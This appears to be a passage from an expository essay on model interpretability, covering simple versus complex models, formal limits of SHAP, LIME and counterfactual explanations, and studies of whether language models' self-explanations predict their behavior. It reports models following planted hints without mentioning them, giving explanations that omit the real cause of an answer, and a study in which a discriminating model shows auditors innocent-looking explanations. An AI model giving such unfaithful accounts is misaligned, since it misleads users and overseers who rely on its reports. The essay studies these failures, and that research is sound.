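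Lin and colleagues also found that two inputs aren't always enough. In another dataset, they gave the participants and a regression ten more facts about each prisoner, such as employment and drug use. The half of prisoners that the regression rated riskiest included 80% of those who later returned to prison, while the half that the participants rated riskiest included 58%. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but hardly helped the participants. So the inputs can limit a model's accuracy, and better inputs can raise it without making the model hard to follow.

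### Where complicated models win

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts that enormous neural networks dominate image recognition and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those tasks. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not random, so there is a right answer to learn, however complicated its relation to the pixels. More data and more flexible models therefore keep helping, and randomness never hides a simple model's bias.

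The same reasoning applies to games and mathematics. The rules of Go determine whether a position is winning with perfect play, and logic determines whether a proof is valid. But nobody has found a short set of rules that plays Go as well as AlphaGo or finds proofs like the ones AI systems produced in 2026. In mathematics, people can check the proof, so they lose less by letting a complicated process find it.

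The amount of noise alone doesn't determine how complicated a model needs to be. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a standard, low-noise set of handwritten digits, on which almost any method works because the digits look so different from one another. Predicting from a mammogram who will develop cancer years later is very uncertain, but a short formula still can't do it because the input is an image.

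Noise also depends on the model's inputs. Structural heart disease looks fairly random from age and blood pressure alone, but with an ECG of 30,000 voltages, much of that randomness turns out to be a pattern that a network like EchoNext can detect. The Rashomon argument compares models that use the same inputs, so it doesn't show that people can drop an input they don't know how to read without losing accuracy.

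The same argument leads Rudin and colleagues to expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when people explain a model they have already chosen, even where there is none in predicting the world. An opaque model usually gives the same output for the same input, so a surrogate has to copy a function that has no noise and may be very complicated. A lender might find a seven-endpoint tree that predicts defaults as well as its neural network does, but no tree of that size that reliably predicts the network's output.

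### Recent results on tables of data

Rudin says that complicated neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, and that they can't. That now looks too strong for *tabular data* (data in rows and columns, such as loan records). *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, found that boosted trees were still strong, but that neural networks caught up when researchers gave them more computing time and combined several versions of them. Combining different kinds of model did better still.

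Most surprisingly, *TabArena* found that tabular foundation models excelled on smaller datasets, where simple methods ought to have their best chance. These models are large networks trained on many other tables before they are applied to a new one. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), which uses 51 TabArena datasets, the network takes the past cases as part of its input and predicts the new ones without adjusting its weights for the task.

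This probably helps for the same reason that equal weights do. A method that learns everything from 200 loans will pick up chance patterns in them, but one that starts with good assumptions about tables can ignore many of those patterns. Simplicity and training on other data can both reduce variance, but training on other data doesn't give anyone a process they can follow.

Still, a leaderboard can rank one model above another because of very small differences, which might not matter to a hospital. An average over many datasets also doesn't show how the models compare on any particular one. Some interpretable models are strong competitors, such as the additive insurance model from Laub and colleagues.

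Rudin and colleagues recommend first measuring how accurate opaque models are on a particular problem, then trying to match them with modern interpretable methods. The methods have to be modern because older tree-building algorithms rarely find trees in the Rashomon set. If very different models all score about the same, a simple one is probably worth looking for. If a large network is much more accurate than everything else, it may have learned something that simple models can't express.

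### When the simpler process is better anyway

A simple model can give people better grounds for believing its answers than an opaque one, even if it is equally or slightly less accurate in testing. This is because a test score only measures performance on cases like the test cases, with the same recording errors and gaps.

Someone qualified who reads a simpler model can spot mistakes that tests miss because the test data contain them too. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would have passed any test on those hospital records. Rudin had a similar experience predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from records that included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable data going back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could read the regression and comment on it. Their comments helped her team repair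 the data and refine the question, and the predictions became more accurate.

People can also correct the inputs. Suppose an opaque model gets 730 of 1,000 loan decisions right when the files are accurate, and a simple model gets 720. In practice, errors in the files spoil 30 of each model's correct decisions. If applicants can see which facts the simple model used and get 20 of those decisions corrected, the simple model ends up with 710 correct decisions and the opaque one with 700. The benefit depends on how often files are wrong, whether the people affected would notice, and whether anyone will listen to them.

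The third advantage is being able to foresee when the model will fail. The FICO models were about equally accurate, but if credit agencies changed how they count inquiries, the two-layer model would probably lose much more accuracy than the boosted trees. A lender that can read its model would know to refit it before the change. Test scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because they come from the period before the change. Rudin and colleagues cite research in which changing only the random starting point of training greatly changed how the finished models behaved in use. This advantage matters most when conditions are likely to change and mistakes take years to show up. If conditions are stable and every result arrives the next day, the model's track record will reveal any problem soon enough.

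None of this justifies a large loss of accuracy. EchoNext found 13 more of every 100 structural heart problems than cardiologists did, and a hospital would need very good reasons to replace it with a readable checklist that missed those 13.

People also have to use what they can see of the model to repair it, rather than just lose faith in it. Dawes describes a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis that did better than any of the 29 clinicians in one study. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried it but gave it up because it made obvious errors. The clinicians presumably made more errors, but theirs were harder to see.

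## Can a short account be true of a complex model?

A hospital that keeps a complicated model because it is more accurate still has to explain its decisions, and there may be no short explanation that is always right. One reason is that there are far more possible models than short texts. Twenty yes-or-no inputs give $2^{20}$ possible cases, about a million, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ different models that answer yes or no in each case. There are fewer than $2^{1{,}001}$ texts of at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. For almost all of those models, then, no text that short gives the right answer in every case.

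In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves a general version of this. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, and shows that any explanation with a much shorter program must differ from the model on some inputs. But a large network isn't necessarily complex by this measure. A network with a billion weights might compute the same thing as a ten-line program, which would then explain it perfectly.

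Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold near one case. Local methods such as LIME and counterfactuals rely on this. But people usually want a local explanation because they hope to learn about other cases. Dana wants to know what would happen if she paid off some of her debt, and a doctor wants to know what the model would do with a slightly different patient.

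### A test for whether an explanation adds anything

Günther and colleagues, a group of researchers in Tübingen and Budapest, begin with an explanation that is perfectly faithful and useless: it just repeats the model's output. They therefore ask what an explanation adds to the output, in three steps:

1. Take every model that could be in use, given what the recipient already knows. This set might be all decision trees, for example.
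2. Keep the models that give the observed output for the case in question, $x_0$. Call this set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$.
3. Of those, keep the models for which the explanation would also be valid. Call this set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

An explanation is *informative* if the third step narrows what the model could do elsewhere. To make this precise, draw a random sample S of other cases and list every combination of outputs that the models in each set could give on it. The explanation is informative if, with some probability above zero,

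$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}\big|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}\big|_S$$

which means that the models in the smaller set can produce fewer combinations.

Asking whether the explanation eliminates any models would not be enough. Suppose the explanation is the model's slope at $x_0$, and the model is a decision tree. A tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so the slope is almost always zero. Learning that the slope at $x_0$ is zero eliminates only the trees that jump exactly there. For each of those, another tree jumps slightly to one side and gives the same outputs on the whole sample, so we learn nothing about other cases.

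The test is easy to pass because an explanation only has to exclude some behavior in a tiny region around $x_0$, so failing it is much more significant than passing it. The result also depends on what the recipient already knows. If Dana knows that a model is linear, she can work out the whole model from its output and slopes at one point. If she already knew the slopes too, the same explanation would add nothing.

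### Bending the model next to the explained case

Suppose Dana applies to a second lender, whose model bases its risk score only on how much debt an applicant has. She owes $20,000 and scores 80. The lender explains her score by telling her that, at her level of debt, each extra $1,000 adds 2 points. Dana concludes that paying off $5,000 would lower her score by about 10 points.

Now consider a model that gives everyone a score of 80, so that paying off debt achieves nothing. Its slope is zero, but a very small bend can fix that. With debt x in thousands of dollars, let

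$$\tilde g(x) = 80 + \tfrac{1}{100}\sin\bigl(200\,(x-20)\bigr)\,\varphi(x)$$

where φ is 1 at Dana's debt and falls smoothly to 0 within $10 on either side. At x = 20 this curve has a height of 80 and a slope of 200/100 = 2, exactly as the lender reported. But it never moves more than a hundredth of a point from 80, and it is perfectly flat for anyone whose debt differs from Dana's by more than $10. If the sample includes someone closer than that, we can make the bend narrower.

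The same trick works on any smooth curve through Dana's point, so the explanation doesn't let her rule out any scores the model might have given to a random sample of other applicants. Günther and colleagues prove this for all differentiable functions with any number of inputs. Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't help, because a curve that is never steep can still change direction suddenly.

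Limiting how fast the slope can change does help. If the slope changes by at most β for every $1,000 of debt, then after a change of t thousand dollars the score must be within $\beta t^2/2$ of the straight-line prediction. With β = 0.1, paying off $5,000 would give Dana a score between 68.75 and 71.25. With β = 2, the range would be 45 to 95. The explanation is informative in both cases, but only the first range is narrow enough to help her plan.

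### The same result for SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for the other popular methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | any differentiable function | the slope can't change quickly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
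| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |

SHAP might seem safer than a slope because it takes the whole range of applicants into account. But in its usual form, Dana's credits depend only on the model's average score and on the scores of cases that match her exactly on at least one feature. If the features are continuous, such as income and debt, a random sample will almost never include a match. A deep enough tree can give each person in the sample a tiny branch with any score at all, then adjust some scores elsewhere to restore the average. Dana's credits stay the same. A tree of limited depth eventually runs out of branches, which is why the limit makes SHAP informative. (The trick also fails for her first lender, because yes-or-no features match all the time.)

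SHAP can even be uninformative about additive models, the kind that Rudin and others recommend. For these models, it correctly gives how far each feature's curve is above or below its average at Dana's value. But if the curves can be as jagged as a deep tree's output, she can't infer anything from those heights about the rest of the curves. A lender with such a model should show her the curves.

There are two exceptions. An anchor that holds in every case is always informative, because it guarantees the decision for everyone it covers. So is a counterfactual that is provably the closest, because anyone closer to Dana than that must get the same decision she did. Her first lender could provide both because it had only eight possible applicants to check. In practice, search programs find a fairly close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest. Günther and colleagues plot such a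 counterfactual for a random forest, and a very small step away from it changes the decision back.

If one explanation from the table is uninformative, so is any finite number of them (for anchors, as long as they don't overlap), because a sufficiently flexible model's behavior can change separately near each explained case. This holds even for the thousands of SHAP values that developers often average to get an overall picture of a model.

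The proof is about what people can rule out with certainty. Nobody would expect an ordinary credit model to have a tiny bend at exactly Dana's debt, so the lender's slope may still be reasonable evidence about nearby scores. But Dana is then assuming that the model is smooth, which she did not learn from the explanation. Günther and colleagues leave the question of what people could conclude with high probability to future work.

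### Credits that do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, had already proved a related result about the more specific question of whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Their theorem covers methods whose credits add up to the gap between the output and a reference, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the real one.

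Dana's second lender illustrates the problem. If the average score is 35, her debt must get a credit of 80 − 35 = 45, because there is no other feature to share the difference. The credit is 45 whether the curve is rising or falling at $20,000. An applicant whose score equals the average gets a credit of zero, even if a little more debt would change her score sharply.

With more features the credits are harder to calculate, but they have the same weakness. Suppose someone uses them to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let *sensitivity* be the chance of being right about a falling model, and *specificity* the chance of being right about a rising one, each in the worst case. The theorem says that

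$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

which a coin toss achieves, with 50% for each. The proof requires a model flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way farther off, and ordinary neural networks are.

Researchers do make the inference that the theorem shows to be unreliable. One team studying cancer trials concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow. The rules may well have had no effect, but the team needed to check by changing them.

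The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at more typical ones. In one family of very simple curves, the sign of the credit was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the changes about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

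### The cost of finding an exact reason

A perfect anchor avoids these problems, but finding a short one can take too much computation. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use the example of a journal that rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else is in it. They call a set of facts like this a *sufficient reason*. Their results for models with yes-or-no inputs are roughly these:

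| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | fast | hard | harder still |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the answer? | fast | fast | hard |

"Hard" means that no known method stays fast on every model as models grow, and that no such method exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

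Suppose a network has 100 binary inputs and someone proposes that five of them settle the answer. To confirm this, she has to know that none of the $2^{95}$ ways of filling in the others would change it. There are also about 75 million sets of five to consider. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) explains that finding the smallest set that settles the answer, called the smallest sufficient reason, is especially hard for networks because each set is hard to check and there are so many of them. With a decision tree, checking one set is easy, but there may still be too many sets.

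Allowing a few exceptions doesn't remove the difficulty. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that it can make the search harder, because adding a fact may make a reason worse. Suppose Dana's first lender approves an applicant whose only problem is a late payment. The lender approves 75% of all applicants but only 50% of those with a late payment, so adding that fact makes the reason for her approval worse. But it approves all of those who also have low debt, so adding that second fact makes the reason better. A program that adds one fact at a time therefore can't assume that each addition improves the reason.

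Averaged over all applicants, knowing an extra fact never makes the decision harder to predict. Two random applicants get the same decision 62.5% of the time, rising to 75% if they match on late payments and 100% if they also match on debt. Bassan and colleagues use this property to show that a program can quickly find a set of features that usually determines a model's answers across a fixed dataset and contains no feature that could be dropped. This works even for neural networks. It would help a regulator find out which inputs matter overall, but Dana wants to know about her own case.

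These results also concern the worst case, and programs often solve hard problems quickly when the example is small or has a convenient structure. Still, the results explain why popular tools usually give approximate answers.

### Explanations that disagree or mislead

Since the methods approximate in different ways, they often give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used tools such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

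Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different kinds of model. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. When everyone at Dana's first lender who paid late had also applied online, one version of SHAP ranked her debt above her late payment and the other ranked it below. Both calculations were correct, but they measured different things. A data scientist needs to know what each method measures to use either result safely.

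*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more often. Agreement doesn't make explanations true, since every method could make the same mistake. But the usual methods all describe a linear model correctly, so training for agreement might help by making the network simpler around each case.

A dishonest developer can exploit this freedom. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a model can discriminate while these methods give innocent-looking explanations of its decisions. An auditor who sees only the explanations could therefore clear a biased lender. The informativeness theorems make this less surprising, because an explanation compatible with almost any behavior elsewhere is also compatible with discrimination. The theorems also apply to honest lenders, who may mislead their customers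 unintentionally.

### How much simplicity an explanation needs

Günther and colleagues suspect that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already fairly simple. Their theorems support this for tables of data but don't cover text or images. If they are right, anyone who wants to explain a complicated process afterward has to limit how erratic the process is and tell the recipient about the limit.

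This is much less than Rudin asks for. SHAP is informative about trees with at most 20 levels, but such a tree can have over a million endpoints, too many for anyone to read. A neural network can also be smooth without being readable. So the theorems show that some control over the process is necessary, but not that people must choose between a rule list and no explanation at all. It may be possible to have enough control without making the whole process simple.

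Developers can train a model to be easier to explain. Madsen and colleagues argue that after-the-fact methods fail because ordinary training rewards only good predictions. Training on text with gaps, which they used for Steerling, makes deleting a word a fair test of how much it matters to the model, and developers can add this training to an existing model. Training may also make image networks easier to explain. An ordinary network's slopes often look like noise to people, but they frequently make sense when the network has been trained to resist small disturbances.

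Defenders of after-the-fact explanation can also point out that people often need the answer to only one question. If Dana plans to pay off $5,000, her lender can run the model on her application with that change and tell her the result. By the formal definition, this result is uninformative because it covers only one possible application, which a random sample would almost certainly miss. But the result will apply to Dana once she pays off the $5,000, as long as nothing else in her file changes and the lender keeps the same model. Running the model this way is a simple case of the task-specific methods that Oh recommends.

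Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing, and work out how much of it is necessary to find out whether a model responds to a feature. Suppose its output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature, the feature can move by δ, and a change in output of ε is big enough to matter. Then n random trials detect the response with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

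and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect it about 92% of the time. The number rises steeply when several features can change together, and for ten they estimate about 20,000 trials. The formula also needs L, so even this method assumes that the model can't change too abruptly.

Another answer is to add a guarantee to the explanation. Günther and colleagues show that a slope becomes informative if it comes with a limit on how much it varies and the distance over which that limit holds. Dana's letter might read "each extra $1,000 adds about 2 points, and for debts between $15,000 and $25,000 this rate changes by at most 0.1 per $1,000". That would justify her estimate of 70 points even if the model's scores varied erratically at other levels of debt. The lender would need to establish the limit by examining the model's structure or imposing it in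 training, because testing a finite number of debts can't rule out larger changes in the slope between them.

Finally, real models may be much simpler than the ones in the proofs. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest this is why LIME and plain slopes sometimes worked well on tabular data. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where a developer can check each suggestion and a wrong one does little harm.

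A lender can test whether its model is one of the simpler ones. It could pick 300 applicants at random, predict from each explanation what a particular change would do, and run the model to check. If every prediction were right, the lender could be about 95% confident that such predictions fail for fewer than 1% of similar applicants, however complicated the model is. That would give Dana a good reason to rely on her explanation, though she could still be one of the exceptions.

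## Do language models' accounts of their own answers predict what they do?

If a lender uses a language model, its staff can ask the model why it rejected Dana instead of using LIME or SHAP. The model will give sensible reasons in clear English. But can Dana use those reasons to predict what the model would do if something in her file changed?

### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

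A language model can explain its answer in a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning it writes before answering, or in a justification it writes afterwards.

A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and whatever it has written so far becomes part of its input. A chain of thought written before the answer can therefore influence it, but a justification written afterward can't. For example, if the model writes "6 + 9 = 15" while working out a longer sum, it can use the 15 later.

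But neither kind of account necessarily describes the computation. Billions of arithmetic operations produce each word, including the words of the written reasoning. So a chain of thought can help cause an answer and still omit something in the prompt that mattered more. Models also learn to write explanations largely from human text, which shows how people explain things, not how a neural network works.

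In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One process estimated roughly how big the sum was while another worked out that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described a different method, the one children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

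### Hints that models use but don't mention

Tracing a computation like this takes a lot of work. It is easier to plant a cue in the prompt that could affect the answer and see whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with cues such as a suggested answer, and found that models could follow the cue while giving other reasons in their chains of thought. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that these models also often left out the cue, even when it had decided the answer.

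Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested justifications in the same way. Some of their prompts described a personal dispute from Reddit and added the user's opinion about who was in the wrong. Others were multiple-choice questions with a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers ran each prompt ten times with the opinion or cue and ten times without it, so they knew when the addition had changed the answer. Then they asked the model why it gave its answer.

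They did this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a much larger one, Qwen3.5-397B. When the user's opinion had been decisive, the small model mentioned it as a reason 1% of the time and the large one never did. With the multiple-choice cues, the small model did so 9% of the time and the large one 38%.

Nobody has to plant the cause for this to happen. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its chain of thought explained that the show "was a big hit". The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. (The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the far right didn't mention position either.)

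Sometimes the reasoning omits the real reason for an answer instead of giving a false one. Another user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead, and in 27 of the 30 chains of thought it wrote nothing about how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking character appeared in only 3 of 30 responses, so the model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request.

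### A test based on predicting the next case

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) think tests with hints are becoming less useful because newer models increasingly ignore the hints. They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, as they argue a faithful explanation should. Researchers call this property *simulatability*.

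They took cases from seven public datasets. Most of the questions were predictions about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon quit, or whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. The rest were moral dilemmas about driverless cars. The test has five steps:

1. A language model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
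2. The researchers choose a similar case. For the predictions about people, this is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original case, the answer and the new case, and predicts how the first model will answer the new one.
4. The predictor does this again with the explanation in front of it.
5. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

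Mayne and colleagues ran this on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with 7,000 pairs of cases and five different predictors. They summarize the results with a measure called *normalized simulatability gain*:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. The top of the fraction is how much the explanation improved accuracy, and the bottom is the most it could have improved it. The gain is 100% if the explanation makes every prediction correct, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the predictions worse.

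For Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model from Google, the predictors were right 70.37% of the time without the model's explanations and 81.19% of the time with them. That is an improvement of 10.82 points out of a possible 29.63, or a gain of 36.5%.

This was the best result, and the worst was 11.0%, for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. Fifteen of the 18 models scored above 24%. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a stronger effect of size on a different task, in which models had to edit an input to change their own answer to it. Each doubling in size was associated with a success rate about 12 percentage points higher.

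The averages cover a wide range of results. The gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and only 6.0% on the driverless car dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B on those dilemmas it was −30.4%, so the predictors would have done better to ignore what the model wrote.

Some of the benefit also came from correcting a bias in the predictors, which too often predicted a different answer when something about a case had changed. When the answer actually stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. The two strongest predictors had less of this bias, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. So these explanations may help a capable reader less than the headline figures suggest.

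### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

Perhaps any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors just as much. To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family:

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from an outside model's explanations |
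|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one pair of cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the first employee would leave her company soon. GPT-5.2's main reason was that she had been there for less than two years, while Sonnet's was that her salary was low for someone of her age and education. The second employee was a woman with a higher degree who had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would not leave soon, while Sonnet predicted that she would. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers about the second employee when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

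Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage was statistically reliable in every model family, even Gemma, whose models don't write hidden reasoning they could have looked back at.

But the advantage is small. Explanations from an outside model that was given only the question and the answer provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit seems to have come from a sensible account of why *anyone* might give that answer, which is often right because these models mostly respond to sensible things.

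### Explanations that misled every predictor

Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. (This slightly overstates the harm, since the definition doesn't require that any of them would have been right without the explanation.)

In one dilemma, a driverless car's brakes have failed. It can go straight into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing against a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to go straight. Opus's explanation cited a principle against actively harming people, while GPT-5.2's was that swerving creates a new danger for people outside the car.

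Then the researchers swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. Both arguments apply just as well to this version, so anyone who believed them would expect the car to go straight. But both models chose to swerve. In each version they chose the outcome that killed the men, which neither explanation mentioned.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something similar with the income data. It predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and its explanation was mainly that she was an executive. When the woman was black and divorced but had the same job, it predicted that she didn't earn over $50,000. Its first explanation had not mentioned race or marital status.

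Across the income data as a whole, a change in race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but a change in education or occupation did. These figures don't support the conclusion that models hide their prejudices, though these two cases might suggest it. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have difficulty describing how they use the features that matter most for the task.

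Some predictions are wrong because a model may answer the same question differently each time. To measure this effect, the researchers ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated the gain for an ideal predictor that knew each model's most common answer to every question. The ideal gain was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual gains of 35.6% and 34.9%. So randomness accounts for some of the shortfall, but most of it comes from explanations that leave out or misstate what mattered.

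### Does step-by-step reasoning help more?

Unlike a justification, a chain of thought can influence the answer, so we might expect it to be a better guide to the model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two. They collected both kinds of explanation from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 for yes-or-no questions that take some thought, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Two other language models then predicted how the first three would answer altered versions of the questions.

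Chains of thought raised the weaker judge's accuracy by an average of 30.2 percentage points, and justifications raised it by 31.5. For the stronger judge, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. The extra steps in chains of thought gave no advantage over justifications. The gains look much bigger than those Mayne and colleagues found, but these judges could also decline to guess, and some of the improvement may just come from explanations making them more willing to guess.

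The three models Hong and Roth studied are old, and they wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to think step by step. Current models are trained extensively to reason, so the result might not apply to them. But Mayne and colleagues found something similar with the newer Qwen 3 models. The models' justifications helped predictors more than their chains of thought did, although the chains of thought were over five times as long. One likely reason is that the researchers asked the models to include the important factors in their justifications, while a chain of thought is for working on the problem and can bury those factors in 700 words.

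Hong and Roth also tested GPT-4's explanations on 28 people. The participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They did best when an explanation contained a criterion they could apply directly to the next question. Otherwise, a persuasive detail could mislead them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took it to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

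### Why both kinds of evidence can be right

Suppose Dana's lender uses a language model, and a clerk has added a note to her file that reads "I'd refuse this one." The model refuses her and cites her late payment and high debt. If it would have approved her without the note, its explanation fails the hint test because it leaves out the note. But most files have no such note, so if the model usually refuses people with a late payment and high debt, the same explanation will help staff predict its decisions on other applicants. It will therefore score well on the test that Mayne and colleagues use.

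A model can easily do badly on a hint test and fairly well on simulatability gain, or the reverse. A hint test measures whether an explanation includes one particular cause, which researchers usually choose because models are unlikely to mention it. Simulatability gain measures whether explanations help, on average, to predict a model's answers when ordinary features change.

Neither test shows whether the explanation describes the model's internal steps. Someone who believed Claude's claim that it carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right, but would be wrong about how it adds. Mayne and colleagues call their measure faithfulness, but it is closer to the fidelity of a surrogate model. They make the comparison with LIME and SHAP themselves.

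The choice of cases matters as well. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that searches for unexpected behavior, then varies the prompt to find the cause. For example, when the model Gemma 3 27B read code with a function called randomNum(max, min), it got the range of the function's results wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the misleading names were the cause.

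They then gave predictors a record of each conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behavior. Adding explanations from the two Qwen models didn't help any of the five predictors do better than with the record alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because they studied oddities and mistakes in open-ended conversations, instead of yes-or-no judgments about tables of data.

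This fits with how well the outside models' explanations worked. Sensible reasons help predict what a model will do when it behaves sensibly, but not when it picks a television show because of its place on a list. Unfortunately, people are most likely to want an explanation when a model has done something strange.

### Training models to describe themselves

Developers train language models to give good answers and rarely check whether a model's description of itself matches what it does in other cases. But researchers can find out how a hint affected a model's answer by removing the hint, so they can produce thousands of correct descriptions of these effects and train a model on them.

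Li and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B to say whether and how its answer would change without them. It was exactly right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to answer the same questions about Qwen, reached only 58.1%.

The researchers also replaced some of Qwen's internal activity as it processed one prompt, such as "Paris is the capital of", with activity from another, such as "Rome is the capital of". They trained Qwen and Llama to predict how each swap would affect Qwen's output. Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for Qwen without the training. These predictions come closer to describing a computation than anything in the tests above, but each covers only the effect of a single swap, not how the steps fit together.

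Training a model to describe its behavior could also change that behavior, so the model might learn to describe a version of itself that no longer exists. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on descriptions of their original behavior, with a penalty to keep that behavior from changing much, but it still changed a little. Where the old and new behavior differed, the models' explanations matched the new behavior 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks, even though all the descriptions in the training data were of the old behavior.

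Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behavior better. Guo and colleagues also found that when they altered the internal activity of a model trained with the penalty, its answers and explanations tended to shift together. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This finding suggests that the explanations had come to depend on some of the same processing as the answers, and it is better evidence of faithfulness than accurate predictions alone.

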